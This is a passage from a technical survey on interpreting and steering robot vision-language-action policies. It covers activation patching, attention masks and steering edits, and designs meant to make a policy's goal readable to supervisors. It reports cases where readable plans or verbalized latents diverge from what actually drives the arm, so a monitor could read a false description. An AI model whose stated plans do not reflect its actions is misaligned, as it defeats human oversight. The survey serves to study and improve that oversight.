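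On 20 new combinations of this kind, pi-0's success rose from 9% to 83%. The policy therefore had the necessary movements and could join them when given an external signal to switch. But much of the gain doesn't require access to latents, since changing the written instruction halfway through raised success to 69%. With a blank instruction, the blend reached only 25%, so it still depended on the written instruction.

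Four of the combinations show that the text latents select a location learned in training. In one, orange juice was where the wine bottle had been in training, and the wine bottle was elsewhere within reach. Li gave the policy the words and text latent for picking up the wine bottle. The arm went to the bottle's old place and picked up the juice. The policy succeeded in 85% of runs on these four tasks because its movements did not depend on where the named object was.

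This is the instruction shortcut operating inside the network. Editing the latent changes which remembered place the arm goes to, so an inspector who labelled the latent "wine bottle" would be wrong about what the robot was going to pick up.

### Steering speed, height and object choice

Some edits change how the arm moves and leave its target alone. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with the feed-forward part of each backbone layer. It adds up fixed vectors wᵢ, each multiplied by the activity fᵢ of one neuron:

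FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x)wᵢ

The researchers compared each wᵢ with the model's vocabulary and picked neurons whose closest words related to concepts such as "fast" or "slow". While the robot worked, they held the activity of 10 or 20 of these neurons at a fixed value. In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved about 28% further on average when they fixed the "fast" neurons than when they fixed the "slow" ones.

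The researchers tried the same on a real UR5 arm with pi-0-FAST, a version of pi-0 that outputs actions as tokens. Editing the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and editing the "slow" neurons produced the slowest planned movements, but the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. Editing random neurons had almost no effect, and adding the words to the instruction had less effect than editing the chosen neurons. In the speed tests, the arm carried out only the unedited actions, while the researchers recorded what the edited versions would have done. The robot never had to choose between objects in these tests, so the results concern only movement.

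Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from a linear probe and make the smallest edit that brings its prediction into a desired range. Let W be the probe's weights, ξ its current prediction and m the highest value allowed. If ξ is above m, the edit is

u = (m − ξ)W / ‖W‖²

For example, if W = (3, 4), the prediction is 10 and the limit is 5, then u = (−0.6, −0.8). Adding u lowers the prediction from 10 to the limit of 5. The method adds the same u to every token and increases computing time by about 1%.

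The edit always satisfies the probe, so only the robot's behaviour can show whether the edit had any other effect. With the edit, pi-0.5 stayed within the limits better and still did its tasks, both in simulation and on a real arm. Grant and colleagues report that the method also changed which object pi-0.5 chose. They mention a study by Swann and colleagues that used sparse-autoencoder features to steer pi-0.5's choice of object when the instruction was empty.

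An edit that changes which object the robot reaches for is more likely to have changed its goal than one that changes the arm's speed or height. But if the cup is on the left, an edit that makes the arm go left will look the same as one that makes it go for the cup. To tell them apart, the inspector has to swap the objects' positions and apply the same edit again.

COAST, a method by Miao and colleagues (2026), keeps the task fixed. As Grant and colleagues describe it, COAST pushes one layer's activations towards a subspace associated with successful runs, which raises success at the commanded task in pi-0.5, pi-0-FAST and GR00T N1.5. The robot might be going to the right object more often, or grasping the same objects better. We can't tell which from success rates alone, so these results aren't evidence that COAST edits the robot's goal.

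| Edit | What happened | What it demonstrably changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late decoder layers, Grant and colleagues | The arm repeated a recorded path | Movement |
| Instruction positions in the backbone, Grant and colleagues | A missing task returned | Choice of task, by object or place |
| Text latents, Li | Two known tasks joined, at remembered places | Choice of place |
| Whole prefix, Chen and colleagues | The arm moved towards another target but didn't finish | Direction of the reach |
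| Selected neurons, Häon and colleagues | Slower or lower movement | Movement |
| Smallest linear edit, Buurmeijer and colleagues | Limits respected, another object chosen | Movement, and choice of object or place |
| One layer, COAST | More success at the same task | Performance |

### An edit that would separate an object from a place

An inspector could tell whether the robot's goal is an object or a place by combining the edits with the moved-object test. Suppose the instruction names soup, and the milk has been moved from its training place. The inspector runs a second copy of the backbone on the same live images with the instruction "pick up the milk". For every action chunk, the inspector copies the second copy's activations at one layer into the first copy, but only at the instruction's token positions.

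If the arm goes to the milk's current position, the copied activations select an object that the policy can find. If it goes to the milk's old position, they select a location. If it still goes to the soup, the network may already have passed the goal on to activations that were not replaced, or input from the scene may have outweighed the edit. Copying activations from a reworded soup instruction should change nothing, and substituting a random vector of equal length should not make the arm favour the milk.

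At the first layer, this edit is the same as changing the instruction, so the inspector learns no more from it than from the behavioural test. To learn more, the inspector has to repeat the edit at deeper layers and find where it stops working.

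## Tracing which route carries the instruction to the action decoder

Copying activations at the instruction's positions can fail to redirect the arm because the network has already passed the goal to other tokens. In pi-0.5, the backbone's image tokens can attend to the instruction, and the action decoder can attend to both sets of tokens. The word "soup" can therefore influence the arm by two routes. In the direct route, the decoder reads the word from the instruction's tokens. In the image route, the image tokens take up the word first, so that the patches showing the soup stand out, and the decoder then reads those patches.

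The two routes can steer the robot differently. If someone moves the soup, the image route may steer the robot to the soup's new position while the direct route steers it to where the soup stood in training. A probe could find "soup" on both routes, and swapping the whole prefix, as Chen and colleagues did, changes both at once. To learn what each route does, an inspector has to block them separately.

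Some policies lack the image route. Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, point out that image tokens in MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 cannot attend to the instruction that follows them, so the text tokens have to combine the words with the image. (This study is separate from the sparse-autoencoder work of Swann and colleagues.)

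### Masking attention between groups of tokens

An attention mask closes a route without changing the image, the instruction or the weights. To stop the tokens in group X from reading those in group Y, the inspector adds a term to the attention scores:

αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ + mᵢⱼ)

Here mᵢⱼ is −∞ if token i is in X and token j is in Y, and 0 otherwise, so each blocked pair gets a weight of exactly zero. The mask has to cover every layer, because the information could cross at any layer left unmasked.

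Blocking a token's attention to some words makes its other attention weights grow, because the weights must add up to one. If the token gave 20% of its attention to the blocked words, its other weights rise by a quarter. A change in behaviour could come from these larger weights instead of the missing words.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, used one mask to close the image route, by stopping the image tokens from attending to the instruction, and another to close the direct route, by stopping the action tokens from attending to it. They checked that both masks worked. With the image route closed, reordering the instruction's words did not change the image tokens' keys and values. With the direct route closed, overwriting the instruction's keys and values did not change the actions, although it changed them in every episode when the route was open.

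The masks don't completely separate words from vision. The instruction's tokens also contain information from the image, so the direct route can carry visual information too.

### Six policies and two shortcuts

Before cutting any routes, Zhang and colleagues sorted six policies by the shortcut each one takes. They used five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the requested object's training position in 796 of 800 episodes, and never on the object itself. Pi-0.5 closed it at the training position in 121 of 200 episodes and on the moved object in 42.

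Moving the target can't distinguish between the two shortcuts, so a second test kept the scene the same and changed which object was requested. The three possible destinations were all in different places.

| Policy | Episodes | Scene's usual target position | Named object's training place | Named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
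| pi-0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| pi-0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| pi-0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA (a vision-language-action model designed for speed) mostly relied on the scene shortcut, while the three pi models mostly relied on the instruction shortcut. Pi-0.5 was the least consistent of the pi models.

### Whether the name finds the object

The researchers then measured how much the tokens of an object's name attend to each part of the image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30% in pi-0.5. In pi-0 and pi-0-FAST, the attention didn't follow the bottle. Across nine moved objects, pi-0.5's attention to the named object averaged 6.4 times the image average, compared with 0.8 times for pi-0.

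This difference existed before fine-tuning on LIBERO. All three models use the same pretrained vision-language model, PaliGemma, whose attention follows a moved object. The general-purpose version of pi-0.5 kept this ability, while those of pi-0 and pi-0-FAST lost it.

In pi-0.5, the image tokens also mark the named object. When Zhang and colleagues replaced one object's name with another's in the instruction, the keys at the patches showing those two objects typically changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the keys elsewhere. In pi-0, the keys at those patches changed only about half as much as the others.

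An example from Jiang and colleagues seems to contradict this: pi-0.5 still attended to the tomato sauce after they asked for BBQ sauce. But BBQ sauce is an exception in Zhang and colleagues' data. In all ten frames they examined, another object's name drew more attention to the BBQ sauce than the name "BBQ sauce" did. The example may therefore only show that pi-0.5 identifies BBQ sauce badly.

### Cutting each route in pi-0.5

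The cuts test directly whether the arm uses information about the moved object, which attention to the object doesn't establish. The table shows where the gripper first closed in 200 episodes with swapped objects.

| Route closed | Moved object | Its training place | Other training place | Elsewhere | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 | 5 |
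| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 | 8 |

The "other training place" is the second of the two positions where the target in LIBERO's Object suite always stands during training. In two of the five tasks, the swap put the moved object there. The arm might go to that position just because of its training, so the researchers didn't count those cases as reaches. That left 120 of the 200 episodes. Of these, the arm reached the moved object in 24% with both routes open, in none with the image route closed, and in 53% with the direct route closed. Including the two excluded tasks gives a similar pattern, with 43, 6 and 104 reaches out of 200. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition produced consistent results.

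This is good evidence that pi-0.5 uses the image route to find moved objects, and that the direct route works against it.

The bottom row complicates the explanation because the gripper still closed at one of the two training places in 160 of 200 episodes with both routes closed, when the decoder receives nothing from the instruction. The images alone can therefore lead the arm to familiar places. When only the direct route was reopened, the gripper closed at the object's own training place in 112 episodes, up from 86, and at the other in 33, down from 74. The words on that route seem to help select between two places that the arm already tends to reach from the images alone.

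Another experiment supports this. On the orange juice task, Zhang and colleagues removed the instruction from the image tokens and let the decoder read an instruction for a second object. In all 50 episodes, the gripper closed where that object had been during training, compared with 30 episodes when the decoder read no instruction.

In the original scenes, closing the direct route made almost no difference. The arm reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes and completed the task in 196, the same number as before. In the larger repeat, the arm still reached the object in 213 of 250 episodes with the image route closed. Either route is usually enough when the soup is in its training place, so you can't tell from successes there that the two routes conflict.

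VLA-Trace (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had already applied similar masks on the original LIBERO tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that removing the decoder's direct access to the instruction had little effect, while disrupting the exchange between words and images in the backbone could do far more damage. The tests with moved objects show that the direct route matters more than that result alone might suggest.

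### Using the cuts to correct the policy

Zhang and colleagues also used the masks to correct pi-0.5's movements without retraining it. At each flow-matching step, they compute the velocity three times: normally (v), with the image route masked (v₁), and with the direct route masked (v₂). The effects of the routes are

v_image = v − v₁

v_direct = v − v₂

They then use the velocity

ṽ = v + a·v_image − b·v_direct

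with a = 5 and b = 1. For example, suppose the soup is on the right, but the policy would move left at −1. If masking the image route gives −1.2 and masking the direct route gives 0.1, the effects are 0.2 and −1.1. The corrected velocity is −1 + 1 + 1.1 = 1.1, so the arm goes right. (For this purpose, the image mask blocks only the main camera's tokens, and only from reading nouns and the words attached to them.)

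On all ten Object tasks with swapped objects, pi-0.5 reached the target in 52.6% of episodes with the correction, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers had tuned a and b partly on episodes from the evaluation, but the gain was similar on episodes they hadn't used for tuning, where the rate of reaching the target rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

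The method uses no outside information about where the object is, so the additional reaches must rely on information pi-0.5 already had. Reaches rose from 0 to 46 out of 50 for milk but stayed at zero for BBQ sauce, ketchup and salad dressing.

Fang and colleagues' guidance, by contrast, amplifies the effect of the whole instruction, so it strengthens both routes, including the one that leads to the wrong place. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the soup, the gripper reached the soup 5 times out of 50, down from 21, and mostly closed on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been during training.

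### How far the object has moved

Moving an object only a short distance can make a policy look better than it is. The researchers moved three objects in LIBERO's Goal suite to new positions and left their training positions empty. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the arm reached the object.

| Policy | Under 20 cm | 20–30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
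| pi-0 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| pi-0-FAST | 80 | 50 | 3 |
| pi-0.5 | 100 | 55 | 24 |
| pi-0.5 with the correction | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Pi-0 and pi-0-FAST reached many nearby objects even though their attention didn't follow the name to the new position. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they did so by visually correcting a remembered reach near its end, as Chen and colleagues found in pi-0.5. In pi-0.5, the decoder's attention to the target does weaken as the gripper gets further from it.

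An inspector who moves the soup only 10 cm could therefore mistake this local correction for a search for the named object. Moving the soup more than 30 cm is a stricter test, provided the arm can still reach it.

Failures at these distances don't necessarily mean the policy lacks the motor skills. When the researchers replaced v_image with a push in the true direction of the target, pi-0.5 reached 81% of the objects that had been moved more than 30 cm, but completed only 18% of the tasks.

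### The scene or a recalled place

Jiang and colleagues instead describe pi-0.5 as led by the scene. When they named a different object in the Object suite, the arm still approached the scene's original target in 86.5% of trials. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the gripper closed at the scene's usual target position in only 18% of episodes, and in 79% it closed where the named object had been during training.

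Jiang and colleagues requested each of the other objects in every scene, while Zhang and colleagues used only five combinations of scene and request, which they chose to keep the possible destinations apart.

This selection matters because the suite has only two training places. The distances that Zhang and colleagues report for moved objects imply that five of the ten objects were trained at each. If the named object shares a training place with the scene's usual target, both shortcuts send the arm to the same spot, and a policy that recalls places will look as if it follows the scene. For any target, four of the nine other objects share its training place. LIBERO's Object suite can separate the two explanations only when the named object and the usual target were trained at different places, so an average over all requests mixes them.

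This overlap may not explain the whole disagreement. If the named object's training place is the other one, a policy that recalls places should go there and pick up whatever it finds. That might be the named object, which could account for part of the 13.0% of trials in which pi-0.5 approached it. But it would often be a third object, and only 0.5% of trials ended that way if Jiang and colleagues counted no trial twice. So either few of their requests named such an object, or pi-0.5 did follow the scene in many of them. Sorting their trials by the named object's training place would settle this.

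### Finding the layers that matter

Masks show which tokens carry the instruction. Patching one layer at a time can show how deep in the network the instruction has its effect. Wulff and Cangelosi ran pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with a correct instruction and with an altered one. They then restored the activations from the correct run at one decoder layer ℓ of the altered run, and measured

AcP(ℓ) = M(aℓ ← aℓ,clean) − M(aℓ,corrupt)

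M is the flow-matching loss, measured against the demonstrated movement. A negative change in M means restoring the layer brought the prediction closer to the demonstration.

This method needs an extra run for every layer and position. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation that needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total:

AP(ℓ) = (aℓ,clean − aℓ,corrupt)ᵀ ∇M

Attribution patching takes the gradient at the altered run's activations and assumes that the loss changes linearly, so its estimate can be badly wrong when the loss curves. For example, suppose the loss is M = a², and the activation a is 0 in the altered run and 2 in the clean run. The gradient at 0 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect, while the true effect is 4.

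Wulff and Cangelosi tested 10,000 time steps from LIBERO's ten long tasks. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated effects were concentrated in roughly the first ten decoder layers, with a periodic pattern that matched the placement of the cross-attention layers. In pi-0.5, they were strongest in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. Reversing direction words, such as changing "left" to "right", had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. In GR00T, replacing an object's name with that of an absent object had about the same effect as replacing it with a synonym, which is some evidence that the decoder doesn't use the noun to find its target.

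The approximation correlated strongly with true patching in GR00T N1.7 (0.946) but barely in pi-0.5 (0.089). For inverted directions at four of pi-0.5's layers, its estimates had the wrong sign and were far too small (0.0002 to 0.0013, compared with −0.05 to −0.35 from true patching). True patching on selected layers did confirm that pi-0.5's early layers matter, but the approximation isn't reliable enough to use alone on this model.

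All these effects are measured as distance from the original demonstration. They show that the words influence the predicted movement, but not that the policy uses them correctly.

### Large effects with little change in similarity

Wulff and Cangelosi also compared activations before and after each change using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This measures whether two sets of activations have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. In its common linear form, with the average activation subtracted from each set,

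CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is the activation vector for one input, the matching row of Y is the vector after the change, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means the two patterns of similarity are identical.

In GR00T N1.7, inverting direction words had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement but left CKA almost unchanged. The researchers didn't clearly find this combination in pi-0.5. They suggest that words like "left" and "right" have similar vectors, so exchanging them changes the activations only slightly.

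CKA could also miss a large change of this kind, so a high CKA is weak evidence that the goal is unchanged. Suppose one coordinate of the latent is +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", and the change swaps the two words in every instruction. The sign flips for every input, so the similarity between any two inputs stays the same and CKA remains exactly 1, even though the robot now reaches to the wrong side.

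### Where object and location travel

Swann and colleagues replaced what the backbone supplies to chosen decoder layers and left the rest of the computation alone. They also patched activations inside the backbone. In the interface experiments, they scored how far the edit moved the predicted path τ towards the path for the other object:

E = ⟨τ_patched − τ_original, τ_other − τ_original⟩ / ‖τ_other − τ_original‖²

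E is 0 if the edit has no effect in that direction and 1 if it moves the path all the way. Unlike the action lens of Jiang and colleagues, E records the direction of the change.

They chose scenes that test whether the copied activations encode an object or a place. Suppose the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. The copied activations come from another run in which the two fruits have swapped places and the instruction asks for the banana, so both runs begin with a reach to the left. The arm should turn right if the activations encode "banana" and keep going left if they encode the left-hand location.

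In pi-0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, the noun's activations in the early to middle layers determined the target object. Later text tokens carried the object's location. In pi-0.5, image tokens also carried it, which fits the image route that Zhang and colleagues found. The presence of location information in the text tokens also suggests that the direct route isn't inherently a shortcut. The information it carries probably depends on the training data.

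The decoders read most of this information in a narrow band of layers. Replacing the input to three adjacent layers gave an E of over 0.7 in pi-0.5, nearly 0.7 in MolmoBot and over 0.4 in MolmoAct2. A version of MolmoBot trained with only three of its 36 connections averaged 46.7% success over 3,000 episodes, against 46.9% for the original. On a real robot, pi-0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials when its decoder could read the backbone only at layers 14 to 16, and in 64 when it could read all 18 layers.

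This seems to conflict with the strong early effects that Wulff and Cangelosi found in pi-0.5. But they patched the decoder's own activations, so an early edit could affect every later layer, and they measured any change in the loss. Swann and colleagues measured movement towards another object at the start of an episode, which is more relevant to someone looking for the goal.

### When cutting a route changes nothing

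If blocking a route leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, the policy doesn't need that route in the scenes tested. The route may still carry the goal, because another route may be enough to produce the same behaviour. Detecting this redundancy requires blocking the routes both separately and together, and repeating the test in scenes where they would produce different behaviour.

A mask can also cover too few tokens. When Zhang and colleagues blocked pi-0.5's decoder from reading the object's name but left the rest of the instruction visible, reaches to moved objects rose only from 29 to 30. Blocking the whole instruction raised them to 64. The backbone had already mixed information about the name into the other words' tokens, so the shortcut could still pass through "pick" or "basket".

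In pi-0, blocking the direct route had no visible effect on where the gripper closed after a swap. The gripper closed at the object's training place in 198 of 200 episodes, compared with 197 before. With both routes blocked, it still did so in 128 episodes, so the images were enough in most episodes. The null result for the direct route doesn't show that the words on it had no influence, or that pi-0 was locating the object.

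Pi-0.5's image route produced no reaches in 120 episodes. If those episodes were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence. They came from only three tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

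## Building and monitoring policies whose goal can be read

Pi-0.5's decoder can follow the wrong route because its architecture gives it access to every token from the backbone. A designer can instead choose which vectors the decoder receives and train them to carry the goal in a form people can read.

| What passes to the decoder | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask in words | A person can read and edit it | Slow to generate, leaves out exact positions |
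| Predicted image or image features | Shows where things should end up | Images are slow to generate, features need a readout |
| Points or a path in the image | Picks out one object without naming it | Doesn't show which object the user meant |
| Tokens trained on task and action information | Probes can read both before the decoder runs | A movement plan can pass for a goal |
| Unconstrained latents | No extra labels or training terms | Training doesn't fix what any vector stands for |

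A readable goal is of little use to a supervisor if the arm follows something else. In LCB, for example, the large model generates a sentence that never reaches the policy that moves the arm. An inspector therefore has to check, for each design, whether the readable part controls the action.

### Whether the arm follows the written plan

Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they act. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes the functionality of this text (whether it improves performance) from its faithfulness (whether it reflects the process that produces the action). Text can improve performance without being faithful. For example, training on written reasoning may improve the backbone's vectors even if the decoder never uses the text.

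According to the same paper, researchers who consider faithfulness usually check whether the action agrees with the text. But the two can agree even if the decoder ignores the text, because both can have the same cause. For example, a familiar table might prompt the backbone to write "pick up the soup" and also prompt the decoder to reach for the soup.

An edit test can distinguish these cases. The inspector lets the policy write its plan, changes "soup" to "milk" in the plan, and keeps the images, the instruction and the decoder's starting noise the same. If the arm goes to the milk, the plan governs the choice of target. The test needs the same controls as a test that changes the instruction: a reworded plan, a plan of random words, and milk placed away from its position in training.

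*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports such a test on DeepThinkVLA, a policy that reasons in plain text. The researchers gave it a corrupted instruction but replaced its reasoning with the text it writes from the intact instruction. On LIBERO's Goal suite, this recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to the corruption. They had registered the test in advance, so they couldn't choose a favourable measure afterwards. Corrupting the reasoning also made the robot's behaviour worse, and across all 40 LIBERO tasks it did the most damage where only language determines the goal.

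This is good evidence that the text determines which task DeepThinkVLA performs. It doesn't show that the policy finds the named object, because the Goal suite's tasks share one scene and the policy could be using the text to select a remembered place.

A robot can also fail to carry out a plan it is following. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines an "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome of the actions. It attributes most task failures to the action module not executing the plan, and proposes checking the match at run time. This notion of faithfulness is broader than the first one, because a robot that reaches for the soup as planned and knocks it over has a gap between plan and outcome, even though the plan may have governed the reach.

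### Commands between two models

A plan can also pass between separate models. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained low-level policies to follow many kinds of command, including subtasks, simple motions such as "move left", points in the image and paths for the gripper. They used other models to annotate existing recordings, expanding about 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands. A high-level model reads the user's request and issues commands to the low-level policy, which never sees the request. The request can therefore influence the arm only through commands that a supervisor can read.

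When a person issued the commands, the robot completed nearly all of its tasks. But the person could revise the command every two seconds, so the result shows only that some sequence of commands works, and the policy may not obey each one. For example, the arm went to the wrong banana after a pointing command, and it grasped a mushroom when told to reach for a hammer. Even the response to "move left" depends on the scene, because the arm tends to move left towards an object.

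A supervisor who reads "reach for the hammer" knows the high-level model's command, but not where the arm will go. Points were the most effective commands for unfamiliar objects, whose names the policy doesn't recognise, while motion commands were best for tasks involving spatial relations.

The high-level model also writes a rationale before each command. It learned to do this from explanations that Gemini wrote afterwards for commands taken from the recordings. Performance fell when the researchers left out the rationale, so writing it probably helps the model choose commands. But the low-level policy doesn't receive the rationale, so a monitor should read the command.

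### Predicting the desired state

Words leave out most of what a camera sees. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, have the backbone predict how the scene will look a moment later, in the features of its own vision encoder. The backbone receives the image, the instruction and 64 learned tokens, one for each patch of the image. Its output x at those tokens is trained with the loss

L_world = ‖xₜ − Enc(oₜ₊ₕ)‖²

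where Enc is the frozen vision encoder and oₜ₊ₕ is the image H steps later. The decoder receives x, the features of the current image and the robot's joint state, but no instruction. Its job is to find the movement that leads from the current state to the predicted one.

In the first half of training, the decoder trains on the features of the real future image while the backbone learns to predict them. In the second half, the decoder uses the backbone's predictions, and the action loss adjusts both parts. The first stage matters because the real future image shows where the arm went. This information improves action prediction even in scenes that appeared with only one task, where the instruction would add nothing.

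On the 24 RoboCasa tasks, DIAL succeeded in 70.2% of runs. The best competing method reached 55.0% and GR00T N1.6 reached 47.6%. The researchers then compared interfaces using a tenth of the demonstrations:

| Interface | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary vision-language features, backbone frozen | 21.8% |
| Ordinary features, backbone fine-tuned | 30.6% |
| Future prediction as a training task only | 51.9% |
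| Predicted tokens added to the ordinary features | 49.6% |
| The same, plus a separate view of the image | 47.2% |
| DIAL with another encoder's features | 47.2% |
| DIAL | 58.3% |

The DIAL paper takes the fall in success from 49.6% to 47.2% as a sign that direct access to the image encourages the policy to ignore the prediction. With 1,200 runs for each version, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. DIAL's own advantage is too large to be due to chance, but its two-stage training may explain part of it. On a real robot, removing the first stage reduced success from 77.5% to 57.5%.

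The researchers say that this design ensures that the robot's actions follow the backbone's intent. x is a bottleneck for the instruction, which has no other way to reach the decoder. But the decoder also has its own view of the scene, so it could reach for the usual object regardless of x. The researchers' direct evidence about x is a set of pictures in which its main components, shown as colours, resemble those of the true future image. These pictures don't show whether the arm would follow a different x.

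A behavioural result is more informative. Fine-tuning on the real robot used scenes with either a banana or a bowl, never both. When both were on the table, DIAL could pick up the one the instruction named. The instruction reaches the decoder only through x, so x must have influenced the choice.

The part of x that made the difference may not be the part that looks like a future scene. During joint training, the action loss could add information to x that no picture would show. An inspector could test this by replacing x with the encoder's features of a real image in which the gripper has moved towards the milk. The decoder should be able to use these features, since it was trained on features of real images. Replacing x with one computed from the instruction "pick up the milk" would be less informative, because in DIAL that is the same as changing the instruction.

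The short horizon H may also keep x from distinguishing targets that stand side by side. In simulation, H is 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds if the demonstrations run at 20 steps per second, as in the GR00T N1.7 example. Any latent that covers only the next moment of movement may have the same limit.

The model in *LaST0* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts a series of future states, each as three tokens: one for the image, one for the three-dimensional shape of the scene and one for the robot's own state. The paper reports a 14-fold speed-up over policies that reason explicitly. The tokens may be harder for a monitor to use, because averaging a whole image into one token can lose the positions of objects. The part that predicts them may also run only at every second, fourth or eighth step, so the monitor could be reading an old plan.

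### Tokens and latents trained to be readable

Feng, Sun and Li (2026), in *PAIR*, train eight "bridge tokens", one for each step of the next action chunk. First, an autoencoder learns to compress demonstrated chunks and to reconstruct them from damaged copies. A small module then extracts the bridge tokens bᵢ from the backbone's vectors, and an additional loss aligns them with the autoencoder's codes zᵢ:

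L_align = (1/H) Σ [1 − cos(P(bᵢ), zᵢ)]

Here H is the number of steps in the chunk and P is a small learned network. The policy adds the bridge tokens to its action tokens before the decoder's first layer. It no longer needs the autoencoder at run time.

On LIBERO's Spatial suite, the task was readable even without the bridge. A linear probe identified which of ten tasks the robot was doing with 87.8% accuracy from the bridge tokens, compared with 97.0% from the ordinary policy's action tokens after the first layer and 89.6% after the last. The autoencoder's codes gave 35.2%, but they are a weaker baseline because the autoencoder receives only actions, not the image or the instruction. The bridge did make the coming movement readable earlier. A linear readout of its tokens explained 87.8% of the variance in the coming actions before the decoder had started, while the ordinary tokens reached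 84.4% only at the last layer.

The task label may not indicate a goal either. The LangForce experiments showed that the image alone nearly determines the task on the Spatial suite, so a probe could do well by recognising the layout. Feng and colleagues didn't split frames from the same trajectory between the training and test sets, but they also didn't probe runs with changed instructions.

The decoder also receives its usual input alongside the bridge tokens, so it can get the task directly from the backbone. An inspector could test what the bridge tokens control by replacing only those tokens with ones computed for another instruction. PAIR raised performance on LIBERO-Plus from 59.1% to 64.2%, but success on reworded instructions rose by only half a point.

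Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, compress about 250 tokens of written reasoning into six latent vectors z. A small language model, the verbalizer, can turn these back into words. For each example, a teacher model writes several chains of reasoning, and a reward identifies the best (τ⁺) and the worst (τ⁻). Training then minimises the average of

−log σ(β[log(p(τ⁺|z)/p₀(τ⁺)) − log(p(τ⁻|z)/p₀(τ⁻))])

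where p is the verbalizer's probability given the latents, p₀ is its probability without them, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the latents make the good reasoning more likely and the bad reasoning less likely.

The verbalizer's sentences don't drive the arm. The action model reads stored keys and values from five further tokens, which also produce five waypoints on the camera image, so the waypoints are closer than the sentences to what the action model uses. They are still an imperfect guide, because they come from the tokens' final vectors, while the action model reads earlier layers and also receives the image and the instruction separately. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer can produce plausible but inaccurate descriptions, and note that this doesn't affect the robot's actions. A supervisor could therefore read a false description while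 the arm moves normally.

### How much the raw instruction still matters

When the decoder receives both a readable goal and the instruction, CT-VAM's measure, I(A; L | G, O), shows how much information the instruction L adds about the action A once the intent code G and the observations O are known. Li and colleagues distinguish this from I(A; L | O), which can be large simply because the same table allows several tasks.

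Suppose G means "pick up the soup", but there are two cans of soup and the user asked for the left one. If users ask for each can equally often and the robot complies, the user's words provide one bit of information about the robot's first reach beyond what G provides. A monitor that reads only G can't determine which can the robot should pick up.

The value is zero by construction for Li and colleagues' own policy, because that policy receives no words. It is also zero for DIAL when x and the decoder's other inputs replace G and O.

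A value of zero doesn't show that G governs the arm, because a policy that follows only the scene and ignores both the words and the code would also score zero. I(A; G | O) has to be large as well, which the inspector can check by editing G. In a real-robot test of CT-VAM, an operator changed the task number after the robot had opened a box, and again after it had grasped an object. In the run shown, the arm went on to the next step each time. But the scene had also changed at each switch, so changing the number in the middle of a reach would be a cleaner test.

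### Training on counterfactual labels

None of these interfaces removes a shortcut that works on the training data. If a scene only ever appears with the soup task, the backbone can learn to send "soup" for that scene whatever the instruction. LangForce and the guidance methods try to strengthen the instruction's effect without changing the recordings. Training on counterfactual labels, as in the CAST method, changes the data by adding instructions that the robot could have received in a recorded scene, together with actions that would carry them out.

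If a scene has only soup demonstrations, adding an equal number of milk examples raises the information in the instruction from zero to one bit. By contrast, the commands that Chen, Bhatia and colleagues generated redescribe what the arm did and don't add another action it could have taken.

Counterfactual labels should weaken the scene shortcut, but they could strengthen the instruction shortcut unless the objects also move between examples. A policy that follows instructions better may still be no easier to read, so a readable interface is still needed alongside this training.

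| System | What a person can read | Can the instruction bypass it? | Best evidence that it governs the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepThinkVLA | Written reasoning | Possibly | Replacing the text restores success |
| Steerable policies | Commands | No | People redirect the arm, though some commands fail |
| DIAL | Predicted features, with a readout | No | The named object determines the reach |
| PAIR | Bridge tokens, with a probe | Yes | None from edits |
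| Fast-ThinkAct | Sentences and waypoints | Yes | Waypoints share tokens with the action model's input |
| CT-VAM | Task number | No | Switching the number, while the scene also changed |

### Comparing the pursued target with the request

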